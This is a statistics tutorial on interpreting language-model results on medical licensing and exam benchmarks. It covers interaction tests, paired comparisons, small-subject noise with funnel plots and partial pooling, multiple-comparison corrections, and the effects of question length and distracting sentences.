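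Gelman and Stern described the error in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). A significant result in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ, because the second may have fewer questions.

GPT-4o's lead over the clinicians was significant in internal medicine (p = 0.037) but not in major surgery (p = 0.802). In internal medicine, it got 28 more questions right than the clinicians, a lead of 3.7 percentage points. The same lead among the 87 surgery questions would be about three questions, which is far too few for a significant result.

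Very different p-values can come from similar results. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would dismiss the first and treat the second as strong evidence. The two estimates lie 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, so they are 1.53 standard errors apart. If they come from two identical experiments, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, so the gap is only 1.1 standard errors of the difference, which often happens by chance.

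The mistake is still common. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect differed between males and females. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested each sex separately and treated the different p-values as a sex difference. Only 48 papers compared the effects directly and found a result that supported the title. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, calls such comparisons of significance "extremely misleading".

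### Testing whether o1's lead varies

The correct approach is to test the difference between the leads, which statisticians call an interaction. Jung and colleagues measured each lead as an odds ratio, which is o1's odds of a right answer divided by the clinicians' odds. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. In internal medicine they were 717/49 = 14.6 for o1 and 638/128 = 5.0 for the clinicians, a ratio of 2.9. The published figure is 3.22 because the team's statistical model also allowed for some cases being harder than others. An odds ratio of 1 means no lead, and in paediatrics it was 0.88, slightly in the clinicians' favour.

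*Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) shows how to compare two such ratios using only the published intervals. The calculation uses natural logarithms because, on that scale, doubling and halving the odds are equal steps in opposite directions.

- The logarithms of 3.22 and 0.88 are 1.169 and −0.128, so the difference is 1.297.
- A 95% interval is 2 × 1.96 standard errors wide. Dividing the width of each interval on the log scale by 3.92 gives standard errors of 0.186 for internal medicine and 0.513 for paediatrics.
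- The standard error of the difference is √(0.186² + 0.513²) = 0.546.
- The difference divided by its standard error is z = 1.297/0.546 = 2.4, which gives a p-value of 0.017.

o1's odds ratio was 3.7 times as large in internal medicine as in paediatrics, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 10.7. This direct comparison is evidence that o1's lead differs between the two specialties. GPT-4o's lead was significant in only one of internal medicine and major surgery, but the same method gives z = 0.4 and a p-value of 0.71, which is little evidence that those two leads differ.

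However, nothing in the study suggests that the team had picked out paediatrics before seeing the data. Five groups make ten possible pairs, and paediatrics gets noticed because its result looks unusual. Multiplying the p-value by ten, a crude correction for choosing a pair after seeing the results, raises it to 0.17.

Cochran's Q, named after the statistician William Cochran, tests all five leads together. Each log odds ratio θᵢ gets a weight wᵢ equal to one divided by its squared standard error, so precise estimates count for more. The weights are 29.0 for internal medicine, 11.3 for the minor specialties, 3.8 for paediatrics, 2.0 for major surgery and 1.6 for psychiatry. The researcher finds the weighted average θ̄, here 1.153, and calculates

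Q = Σ wᵢ(θᵢ − θ̄)²

Q comes to 7.7. On four degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.10.

The two tests give different results because they test different hypotheses. Paediatrics contributes 6.2 of Q's total of 7.7, while the other four leads differ little relative to their precision. The pairwise test compares only two groups, and its z² of 5.7 is well above the 3.84 needed for a p-value of 0.05. Q covers any pattern of differences among five groups, so it needs to reach 9.49. The pairwise test would be fairer if someone had predicted a smaller lead in paediatrics beforehand, but without such a prediction, Q is the better guide to whether specialty matters.

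A p-value of 0.10 isn't strong evidence for equal leads either. Cochrane warns that this test often misses real differences when there are few groups or little data in each, and notes that some researchers therefore use a threshold of 0.10, which is almost exactly where the Medscape result falls.

A few answers also have a large influence on the result. When Jung and colleagues ran the questions five times, o1 got about 70 of them right in some runs and wrong in others. If o1 had got two more paediatric questions right, the comparison with internal medicine would have had a z of 1.8 and a p-value of 0.07.

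If the interaction is real, the clinicians' scores may explain more of it than o1's do. In paediatrics, o1 scored less than 3 points below its overall average, while the clinicians' vote scored almost 8 points above its own. A smaller lead for o1 can mean that the questions were easy for the clinicians, so a hospital looking for weaknesses in the model should check its accuracy as well as its lead.

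### Pairing answers to the same questions

o1 and the clinicians answered the same questions, so a better analysis would compare them question by question. Questions that both got right or both got wrong say nothing about which was better. McNemar's test uses only those that one side got right and the other got wrong. If the two sides are equally good, each of these questions is like a coin toss.

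*Performance of GPT-4o and o1-Pro on United Kingdom Medical Licensing Assessment-style items* shows how much the choice of test can matter. GPT-4o got 332 of 374 questions right, and o1-Pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing power, got 348. There were 20 questions that only o1-Pro got right and 4 that only GPT-4o got right. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0015, while a test that treats the totals as coming from two separate sets of questions gives about 0.04.

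The Medscape totals don't include the number of questions that both o1 and the clinicians got wrong, and the p-value depends on that number. In major surgery, o1 got 3 questions wrong and the clinicians got 11 wrong. If the clinicians also missed o1's three, only o1 was right on eight questions, only the clinicians were right on none, and the p-value is 0.008. If they had no errors in common, only o1 was right on 11 questions, only the clinicians were right on 3, and the p-value is 0.06.

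Jung and colleagues' model estimates a separate difficulty for each case, which partly pairs the answers. But its odds ratios for paediatrics and psychiatry are the same as those from the raw totals, so the pairing seems to have made little difference in those two specialties.

To test the interaction with full pairing, a researcher would count the questions in each specialty that only o1 got right and that only the clinicians got right, then run a chi-square test on the two rows of counts. In paediatrics, the clinicians would be ahead by one question, but the counts could range from 1 for the clinicians and 0 for o1 up to 9 and 8. Counts of 9 and 8 would be reasonable evidence that o1's lead is smaller in paediatrics than in internal medicine, but with counts of 1 and 0 the comparison would depend on a single question.

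## French exam questions: when some subjects have a handful and others hundreds

The smallest of the five groups in the Medscape study had 75 questions. Researchers who compare thirty specialties rarely have that many for each, so their rankings can put a score based on six questions next to one based on three hundred. This happens in *MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2026), which collected 32,603 French exam questions in 41 medical subjects and reported accuracy by subject for fifteen models.

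### How Bazoge built the test

The questions come from public websites and forums where French professors and students share practice material for the national exam in the sixth year of medical school. There are 17,017 questions with one right option out of five, 10,617 with several right options, and 4,969 that ask for a short written answer. The multiple-choice questions already had subject labels. GPT-4o assigned labels to the written-answer questions that lacked them.

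For the multiple-choice test sets, Bazoge kept only questions that three small open models all got wrong. This left 4,343 of the single-answer questions, about a quarter. Because the filter removed easier questions, scores are lower than they would be on the whole exam. The filter probably also raised the share of questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that picks the correct option gets marked wrong. A medical expert reviewed 150 questions from the three test sets. Nine had incorrect answers, seven had outdated ones, four lacked necessary context, and six were outside the expert's field.

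OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025 and since overtaken by stronger models, did best on the single-answer test, with 73.15%. The table of accuracy by subject doesn't give the number of questions in each, but readers can work it out from the scores. In cytology, the study of cells, every model scored 0%, 16.67% or 50%, which fits 0, 1 or 3 right answers out of 6. Adding up the smallest number of questions that fits all fifteen scores in each of the 32 subjects gives exactly 4,343.

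| Subject | Questions | o3, % correct | Subject | Questions | o3, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 327 | 78.6 | Biochemistry | 103 | 71.8 |
| Haematology | 317 | 80.8 | Forensic medicine | 99 | 72.7 |
| Gynaecology and obstetrics | 280 | 68.9 | Epidemiology | 97 | 53.6 |
| Hepato-gastroenterology | 278 | 64.0 | Ophthalmology | 95 | 83.2 |
| Pulmonology | 248 | 66.1 | Immunology | 91 | 68.1 |
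| Nephro-urology | 227 | 73.6 | Pathological anatomy | 78 | 66.7 |
| Paediatrics | 215 | 69.8 | Genetics | 72 | 88.9 |
| Rheumatology | 209 | 74.6 | Histology | 71 | 76.1 |
| Endocrinology | 207 | 72.9 | Physiology | 69 | 82.6 |
| Infectious diseases | 192 | 74.0 | Microbiology | 63 | 68.3 |
| Neurology | 177 | 80.8 | Pharmacology | 54 | 72.2 |
| Orthopaedics | 172 | 70.9 | Parasitology | 46 | 78.3 |
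| Psychiatry | 142 | 59.9 | Radiology | 28 | 75.0 |
| Ear, nose and throat | 127 | 81.9 | Anatomy | 18 | 77.8 |
| Dermatology | 125 | 83.2 | Cytology | 6 | 16.7 |
| Occupational medicine | 107 | 77.6 | Embryology | 3 | 66.7 |

The ophthalmology score comes from the 2025 preprint of *MediQAl* by Bazoge, because the journal version repeats the occupational medicine row there.

### Why small subjects come out best and worst

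o3 scores between 59.9% and 83.2% on the sixteen largest subjects, and between 16.7% and 88.9% on the sixteen smallest, which include its best subject and its two worst.

Cytology is the extreme case, with only six questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B scored highest, with three correct answers, while o3 got one right. Yet this small model got 12.6% on the whole test, less than random guessing would. The 95% Wilson intervals are 19% to 81% for the small model and 3% to 56% for o3, so these scores are almost no evidence of which is better at cytology. In cardiology, o3 got 257 of 327 questions right and the small model got 36.

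Nine other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, also got exactly one cytology question right. A model with o3's overall accuracy would do that badly on six questions less than 1% of the time. The questions may be unusually hard, or some of the answer keys may be wrong. If two of the six keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 67%.

Statisticians have seen this pattern in many fields. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes a map of kidney cancer rates in US counties. Both the lowest and the highest rates are mostly in rural counties. Both extremes follow from small populations, though one could attribute the low rates to clean air and the high rates to poor access to doctors. In a county of 100 people, a single death moves the rate from one of the lowest in the country to one of the highest.

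Foundations made this mistake when they spent heavily on splitting up large American schools, partly because small schools were common among the top performers. Wainer and a colleague examined 1,662 Pennsylvania schools and found that six of the 50 with the best reading scores were among the 50 smallest, but so were nine of the 50 with the worst. Overall, school size made no difference to average scores at the age tested.

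Bazoge likewise found little association between the number of questions in a subject and accuracy, but that doesn't make the small subjects' scores reliable. Sampling noise pushes some of those scores up and others down, which widens their spread without changing their average much.

The other two MediQAl tests have the same problem. Bazoge named bacteriology, parasitology and semiology (the study of signs and symptoms) among o3's best subjects for written answers, and occupational medicine and endocrinology among its worst. The scores are consistent with each of these subjects having only 2 to 24 questions, out of 4,969. In the test where questions have several right options, rehabilitation was one of the hardest subjects, but it apparently had only two questions. Qwen2.5-72B got one right, and the other fourteen models got neither.

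### Ten specialties with 8 to 27 questions

Small groups can also make one company's models look weak in a specialty. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 321 official sample questions for the US medical licensing exam. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.5%, and all three OpenAI models scored 78.8%. The team sorted 186 of the questions into ten specialties, from immunology with 8 questions to cardiology with 27. They showed the results as a heatmap, a grid of coloured cells, and reported no test of differences between specialties.

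Zhou and colleagues reported that the OpenAI models lagged in infectious disease and psychiatry, scoring 60% to 70%, and suggested that differences in training data might be responsible. Infectious disease had 12 questions, so a score in that range means 8 right answers. A model with a true accuracy of 78.8% in every specialty would get 8 or fewer right about 24% of the time. Chance can just as easily produce high scores. If DeepSeek-R1's true accuracy were 92.5% in every specialty, we would expect it to get a perfect score in two or three of the ten.

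GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also answered the 142 psychiatry questions in MediQAl. GPT-4o got 71 right and DeepSeek-R1 got 69, although DeepSeek-R1 scored six points higher on the whole test. This result shows that the 15 American psychiatry questions can establish little about the two models in general. It doesn't prove that the American gap was chance, because the French questions differ from the American ones.

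The ranking of subjects also varies between models. Bazoge measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every model and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W was 0.31 for single-answer questions, 0.36 for questions with several correct options and 0.51 for questions with written answers.

### Drawing a funnel plot

Hospital league tables have the same weakness. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* (Tu and Gilthorpe, 2007) reanalysed data from 152 hospital trusts after a national newspaper named the English hospital with the highest or lowest death rate. Death rates varied more among small trusts, as statistical theory predicts. The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed the funnel plot as an alternative to league tables, according to *Benchmarking survival outcomes*, and it has become the standard way to compare hospitals.

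Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, explain how to construct one. For a language model, each subject is a dot, with its number of questions n on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the overall accuracy μ. The researcher then draws curved limits above and below it:

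μ ± 1.96 × √(μ(1 − μ)/n)

If every subject had the same true accuracy, about 95% of the dots would fall between the limits. The limits narrow with the square root of n, so halving their width takes four times as many questions. A second pair of limits, using 3.09 instead of 1.96, should contain 99.8% of the dots.

For o3, the 95% limits narrow from 38–100% at 6 questions to 63–83% at 72 and 68–78% at 327. The model scores similarly in anatomy (77.8%) and cardiology (78.6%). The anatomy score, based on 18 questions, is well inside its limits of 53–94%, but the cardiology score is just above its upper limit.

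Twelve of the 32 subjects fall outside the 95% limits, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The chi-square test used for the Medscape groups also gives a p-value far below 0.001. Unlike the Medscape result for o1, this is strong evidence that o3's accuracy differs between subjects, at least on questions like these. The limits may be somewhat too narrow, because some questions share a clinical case and o3 may tend to get them right or wrong together.

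### How much of the spread is noise

A funnel plot can show that subjects differ, but a hospital also wants to know by how much. The obvious measure is the standard deviation of the subject scores, which is 7.6 percentage points for the 29 subjects with at least 28 questions. Adding anatomy, cytology and embryology, which have 27 questions in total, raises it to 12.5 points.

Even 7.6 is too high. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined common measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the gap between the best and worst group. All of them overstate the true differences because each group's score contains sampling noise. For the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, they derived the size of the error:

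expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

The sampling variance of a subject's score is its squared standard error, p(1 − p)/n. Subtracting the average sampling variance across subjects from the observed variance gives an estimate of the true variance. For o3's 29 subjects, this is 58.4 − 18.2 = 40.2 squared percentage points, so the true standard deviation is about √40.2, or 6.3 points. If the true scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of subjects have true scores between 67% and 80%.

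In Lum and colleagues' simulations, the exaggeration grew when they divided the same 5,000 people into more groups. A developer could therefore conclude that a model varies more by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands. Similarly, an evaluator who divides medicine into 40 specialties instead of 10 will tend to see larger gaps, even if the true variation is the same.

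The corrected variance is itself uncertain. A common way to estimate that uncertainty is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed answers with replacement and recalculates the variance each time. This resampling adds more noise. In 1,000 simulations where all groups truly performed equally, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the corrected variance never contained the true value. Lum and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the extra noise as well, and the intervals then contained the true value between 93% and 99.7% of the time in their four scenarios.

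The 6.3-point estimate doesn't explain why subjects differ. On the single-answer test, Bazoge found negligible correlations between accuracy in a subject and its average question length or share of reasoning questions. On the written-answer test, models did much worse in subjects with more reasoning questions (correlation −0.70) and also did worse in those with longer questions (−0.46), so these two factors may confound comparisons between subjects on that test.

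The true spread also changes how to read the funnel plot. Ordinary limits test whether a subject differs from the overall average at all. With enough questions, almost any subject will fall outside them, even if the difference is too small to matter. Pavlou and colleagues describe methods that allow for real variation between hospitals. One adds the true variance to the sampling variance before taking the square root, which stops the limits from narrowing indefinitely. For o3, only epidemiology and cytology would then remain outside the limits. Psychiatry would be just inside, weak but not exceptionally so, given how much subjects vary.

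### Pulling small subjects towards the average

A clinic that needs an estimate for a small specialty has two poor options. The specialty's own score may be mostly noise, while the overall average ignores the specialty altogether. Partial pooling combines them:

estimate = (k + mμ)/(n + m)

Here k is the number of right answers, n is the number of questions, and μ is the overall accuracy. The calculation is equivalent to adding m questions to each subject and assuming the model answered them with accuracy μ. A subject with m real questions gets an estimate halfway between its own accuracy and μ.

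The value of m depends on how much the subjects truly differ. If they differ a lot, the average is a poor guide to any one of them and m should be small. With τ² as the true variance, a standard estimate is

m = μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1

For o3, μ is 0.7315 and τ is 0.063, which gives an m of about 48. Using the uncorrected spread of 7.6 points would give 33 and leave too much noise in the small subjects' estimates. If the subtraction leaves no true variance, every subject gets the overall average.

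In cytology, the estimate is (1 + 48 × 0.7315)/(6 + 48), or 66.9%. In cardiology, it is (257 + 48 × 0.7315)/(327 + 48), or 77.9%.

| Subject | Questions | Raw score | Weight on raw score | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytology | 6 | 16.7% | 11% | 66.9% |
| Anatomy | 18 | 77.8% | 27% | 74.4% |
| Genetics | 72 | 88.9% | 60% | 82.6% |
| Epidemiology | 97 | 53.6% | 67% | 60.1% |
| Psychiatry | 142 | 59.9% | 75% | 63.2% |
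| Cardiology | 327 | 78.6% | 87% | 77.9% |

Cytology moves from last place to fourth from last, above three subjects with much stronger evidence of weakness. The estimates don't depend much on m. Leaving epidemiology out when calculating the spread raises m to about 71 but changes cytology's estimate by only two points.

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested a more elaborate version on general and medical question sets. It pulls each topic's score towards a prediction based on the topic's description, the model's confidence and other features, rather than towards the overall average. They repeatedly drew small samples from large datasets and compared the estimates with the scores on the full data. On multiple-choice questions, the average squared error was 30% lower than for raw scores. The gain was largest for small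 topics. Raw scores were more accurate on one set of text-generation tasks with mostly large topics.

However, partial pooling can hide a specialty in which a model performs dangerously badly. Suppose a model is right only 40% of the time in a rare specialty with six questions. With o3's values for m and μ, the pooled estimate would average about 70%. Even if the model got all six wrong, the estimate would be 65%, so no result on those questions could reveal the problem. The specialty would need 32 questions for its expected estimate to fall below 60%.

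This happens because the method minimises the average error over all subjects, which can leave a large error in one of them. Hospital statistics involve the same trade-off. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015) describes substantial shrinkage in the estimates that Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, publishes for deaths after heart attacks. A small hospital with a truly high death rate can look nearly average as a result.

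An evaluator should therefore publish the raw counts and their interval beside each pooled estimate. From "1 of 6, interval 3% to 56%" for cytology, a laboratory can see that the model may be unsafe there and that nobody has tested it properly. The 66.9% pooled estimate helps predict o3's score on more cytology questions, but it doesn't justify approving the model for cytology work.

It can also help to pool a subject's score towards the average for similar subjects instead of the overall average. For example, cytology could be pooled towards histology and pathological anatomy, if the evaluators chose that grouping before seeing the scores. The full hierarchical regression described later extends this idea.

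### Correcting for many comparisons

If no subject truly differed and the tests were independent, testing all 29 subjects at the 0.05 level would still produce at least one false alarm 77% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 29 tests, a subject needs a p-value of 0.0017 or lower to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

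Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer differences. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/29, the second with 0.05/28, the third with 0.05/27 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subjects. The researcher compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/29, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/29, and so on. The researcher then flags the subject with the largest p-value that meets its threshold and every subject with a smaller p-value. In its usual form, the method requires the tests to be independent or positively related.

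The six smallest p-values for o3 come from comparing each subject with the overall accuracy of 73.15%:

| Subject | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | False-discovery threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology | 0.00001 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| Psychiatry | 0.0004 | 0.0017 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |
| Hepato-gastroenterology | 0.0006 | 0.0017 | 0.0019 | 0.0052 |
| Haematology | 0.0022 | 0.0017 | 0.0019 | 0.0069 |
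| Genetics | 0.0026 | 0.0017 | 0.0020 | 0.0086 |
| Dermatology | 0.0112 | 0.0017 | 0.0021 | 0.0103 |

Without a correction, 11 of the 29 subjects have p-values below 0.05. With the Bonferroni or Holm correction, only three remain significant, all subjects where o3 did worse than average. The false-discovery method adds haematology and genetics, where o3 did better.

Holm suits a public claim that a model is weak in a particular specialty, where one false alarm could do damage. Bonferroni is mainly useful when a researcher wants one fixed threshold, for example to plan the number of questions or to widen all the confidence intervals equally. The false-discovery method suits a first screening to decide which specialties need more questions, because a few false leads do little harm at that stage.

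All three corrections make true weaknesses harder to detect, especially in subjects with few questions. A hospital deciding whether a model is safe enough for one specialty should instead set a minimum accuracy in advance and check whether the whole confidence interval lies above it. With a minimum of 70%, o3 would pass in cardiology, where the interval is 74% to 83%, and fail in anatomy, where its score is nearly the same but the interval starts at 55%.

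## Licensing exams: do longer questions get worse answers?

Every question has a length, so researchers can study the effect of length using all the questions together. Korgul, Bean and colleagues (2023) did this with the Polish medical licensing exam in *Exploring the Landscape of Large Language Models In Medical Question Answering*. They gave nine models 975 questions in English from five sittings between 2021 and 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, scoring 80.3%. Much stronger models have replaced all nine, but the study shows how to measure an effect of length without sorting questions into bins.

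### Reading a logistic regression

An answer is either right or wrong. A straight line fitted to such results can predict impossible values, such as an accuracy of 104%. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting the line to the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(words)

Here p is the probability of a right answer and β₁ is the slope. Korgul and colleagues used the logarithm of the word count because a few questions were much longer than the rest. The model therefore assumes that going from 20 to 40 words has the same effect on the odds as going from 100 to 200.

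GPT-4's slope was −0.53. Doubling the number of words adds ln 2 to the logarithm of the word count, so the log odds of a correct answer change by −0.53 × ln 2 = −0.37, which multiplies the odds by about 0.69. If GPT-4 gets 80% of questions right at one length, its odds are 4 to 1. At twice that length, the odds fall to about 2.77 to 1, or 73% right.

The same slope produces a smaller drop in percentage points when a model scores near the top of the scale. A model that scores 97.4%, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on MedQA, would fall only to 96.3%, but its error rate would rise from 2.6% to 3.7%, an increase of more than 40%.

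Four of the nine models had significantly negative slopes, and none had a positive one. However, 101 of the 975 questions were repeats, which add less information than new questions, so the p-values were somewhat too small. The team also left out answers that didn't clearly name one option. Llama 2 7B gave a usable answer to only 40% of the questions, and if it failed more often on long ones, its slope is based on an unrepresentative sample.

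Bean, Korgul and colleagues (2023) fixed both problems in a revised version, *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?*, which has 874 unique questions and newer models. The slopes for Gemini 1.5 Pro (−0.46) and Phi 3 Medium (−0.71) were significant, while those for GPT-4o (−0.28) and Claude 3 Opus (−0.20) were not. The team inferred that the best models had improved partly by getting better at long questions.

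These slopes are weak evidence for that, though it may be true. A symmetrical 95% interval centred on −0.28 that includes zero must also include −0.56, which is steeper than GPT-4's slope in the first version. As with the Medscape specialties, a significant result for one model but not for another doesn't show that the models differ.

### Using the candidates' scores to judge difficulty

About 8,000 people take the Polish exam at each sitting, and results are available for every question. This makes it possible to check whether a category with a low model score simply has hard questions. The 2023 version gives these averages:

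| Category | Candidates | GPT-4 | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal diseases | 84.4% | 84.5% | +0.1 |
| Paediatrics | 82.6% | 79.6% | −3.0 |
| Surgery | 83.2% | 87.1% | +3.9 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 83.5% | 84.6% | +1.1 |
| Family medicine | 82.7% | 70.8% | −11.9 |
| Psychiatry | 77.3% | 81.4% | +4.1 |
| Emergency medicine | 84.4% | 80.4% | −4.0 |
| Bioethics and medical law | 84.6% | 61.2% | −23.4 |
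| Medical jurisprudence | 85.1% | 66.7% | −18.4 |
| Public health | 83.2% | 81.6% | −1.6 |

The candidates' scores vary little, from 77% to 85%, while GPT-4's range from 61% to 87%. If the questions on bioethics and law were hard for everyone, the candidates should have done badly on them too. GPT-4's score on those questions is consistent with 30 correct answers out of 49, with a 95% interval of 47% to 74%, so chance is unlikely to explain the low score. Bean and colleagues suggest that the models learned from legal texts from many countries, particularly the United States, while the exam covers Polish rules.

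The comparison is limited because the candidates had prepared for this exam. A good doctor trained in Spain might also fail the law questions. The candidates' scores therefore show where GPT-4 is weak compared with Polish graduates, which is what a Polish hospital would want to know.

GPT-4o's scores in the revised version range from 73.9% in bioethics and law to 94.1% in public health. A chi-square test across the ten categories gives a p-value of 0.09, so these differences could be due to chance.

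Candidates' scores could also improve the analysis of length. If the regression included the share of candidates who got each question right as a second predictor, the slope for length would estimate how accuracy changes with length among questions that people found equally hard. Neither version of the study includes this predictor.

If extra length makes a question harder for people as well as for models, adjusting for candidates' scores removes that shared effect, and such a slope would reflect only the model's additional trouble. The adjustment would also be incomplete. The correlation between the candidates' average score on a question and whether a model got it right was only 0.20 to 0.29, so much of what makes a question hard for a model doesn't show up in the candidates' results.

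### A small correlation can still cost several points

Hoch, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing advanced large language models in otolaryngology board examinations*, tested eleven models on 2,576 German questions about ear, nose and throat medicine. They reported negative correlations between question length and correctness for ten of them, from −0.043 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −0.152 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave no figure for GPT-4o, the most accurate model.

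All ten correlations were statistically significant. But with 2,576 questions, any correlation stronger than about 0.04 in either direction is significant, so the p-values are little help in judging how much length matters.

The squared correlation, a common measure of the size of an association, is the share of the variation in results that goes along with question length. It is about 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.152² = 0.023) and 0.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The squared correlation is a poor guide to practical importance when each result is simply right or wrong, so these small shares don't mean the association is negligible.

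Multiplying the correlation by the standard deviation of the results gives the change in accuracy for each standard deviation of question length. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 48% of the questions right, so its results have a standard deviation of 0.50. If the relationship is linear, its accuracy would fall by 0.152 × 0.50, or 7.6 percentage points, for each standard deviation of added length. GPT-4's accuracy drops by about as much on the Polish exam when the length doubles. The same calculation gives a drop of about 2 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

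The range of lengths in a test also matters. Avnat (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, describes EBMQA, a set of 105,222 short questions that a program generated from templates. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered 24,542 of them. The team grouped the numerical questions in six ways, including by length, and drew equal numbers of short, medium and long ones. Across all the groupings, the best and worst groups differed by a median of 7 points.

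The middle half of the EBMQA questions have between 53 and 66 words, including the instructions and answer options. If GPT-4's accuracy fell with length here as steeply as it did on the Polish exam, it would drop by only about 3 points between 53 and 66 words. A test in which nearly all questions have similar lengths can easily miss an effect that would matter for a patient who pastes in three pages of medical history.

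### Why length may not be the cause

In EBMQA, length also depends on the type of question. The median length is 81 words for questions about risk factors and 54 for questions about how often a disease produces a given sign, so comparing long questions with short ones partly compares these two types.

Long exam questions can be harder for reasons other than their length. "Which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy?" has five words and needs one fact. A question of 120 words might describe a tired patient with darkened skin, low blood pressure and abnormal salt levels, and ask which test to do next. The model has to combine the findings, identify a rare disease of the adrenal glands and choose the test that confirms it. If it fails, the cause could be the number of reasoning steps, the amount of data or the rarity of the disease. Deleting a sentence about the patient's job would shorten the question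 without removing any of these difficulties.

Length can also help, because an extra detail may rule out a wrong diagnosis. The slope in an exam study combines all these influences, so although it can predict which existing questions a model will get wrong, it doesn't show whether a patient would get a better answer by writing less.

In *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks*, Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the effect of length from that of medical difficulty by giving models Arabic exam questions and English machine translations of them. For the two models whose results they plotted by length, accuracy fell on longer questions in Arabic but stayed fairly stable in English. If accuracy fell only because longer questions were medically harder, it should have fallen in both languages.

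One possible reason is that the models split Arabic words into more tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 averages 2.39 tokens per Arabic word and 1.52 per English word. But this model scored almost the same overall in both languages, 62.4% in Arabic and 62.9% in English, so the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation. The length curves show rolling averages of accuracy over questions of similar length, and they become unreliable at the long end, where there are few questions. The team also reported no test of whether the slopes differed between the two languages.

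### Changing the length while keeping the case

An experiment can give stronger evidence than a correlation about whether a question's wording or length affects accuracy. The researcher changes the wording or length without changing the right answer, then compares the same model's answers to both versions. Both versions describe the same case, so they match in specialty, rarity and reasoning steps.

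Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added one irrelevant sentence to each question in a US licensing-exam set. In one question, a drowsy man smells of alcohol, and the added sentence mentions that a friend of his aunt carries candy because of her low blood sugar. The added sentence led GPT-4o to answer that the man had low blood sugar. Depending on the model and the type of sentence, accuracy fell by 1.3% to 17.9%. Commercial models lost less than 4% on average, and open general-purpose models lost nearly 11%.

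The added sentence in that example lengthens the question from 98 words to 118, not counting the answer options. At GPT-4's slope from the Polish exam, 20 more words would lower an accuracy of 80% by less than 2 percentage points. The larger losses must come mainly from what the added sentences mention.

Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, tested this more directly. They wrote sentences that each hinted at a particular wrong option, and nine open models lost 19 to 32 points. For four models, they also tried sentences that hinted at the right option. The average accuracy of these four was about 65% on the original questions:

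| Added sentence | Accuracy with the sentence | Accuracy when the model cannot use it |
|---|---|---|
| Hints at a wrong option | 40.8% | 64.4% |
| Hints at the right option | 78.5% | 65.0% |

For the last column, the team blocked the model's attention to the added sentence, so the model could not use it when processing later words. The text stayed just as long, but accuracy returned to roughly its original level. Length itself seems to have had almost no effect at this scale.

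These losses are close to a worst case. For each question, a program wrote up to 24 candidate sentences, and the team kept the one that pushed a separate model most strongly toward a wrong option. Patients rarely add a sentence that misleading. Two reviewers checked 100 of the questions and found that the added sentence never changed the right answer.

Longer additions to a question have mixed effects. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes tests in which medical questions came with 1, 10 or 20 extra sentences. GPT-4.1 and MedGemma 27B did worse as misleading passages grew longer, but the length of passages about alternative or unusual scenarios made almost no difference to their accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered some accuracy as the passages about unusual scenarios grew longer.

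Shortening gives equally uneven results. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, removed either the first or the second half of the background text for medical questions. Accuracy fell below the level with no background when the first half was removed, but stayed at 97% of its original level when the second half was removed.

Experiments outside medicine have used neutral padding to isolate length:

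- *Blank space.* In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), two small open models did worse even when the padding was only whitespace. Some other results improved with length, including Gemini's on school mathematics problems.
- *Repeated sentences.* The tests in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) more than doubled the length of the input with sentences such as "The grass is green." Success rates stayed broadly similar.
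- *Irrelevant text.* According to *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), extra text did much more damage on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, than on SQuAD, whose answers lie in a single passage.
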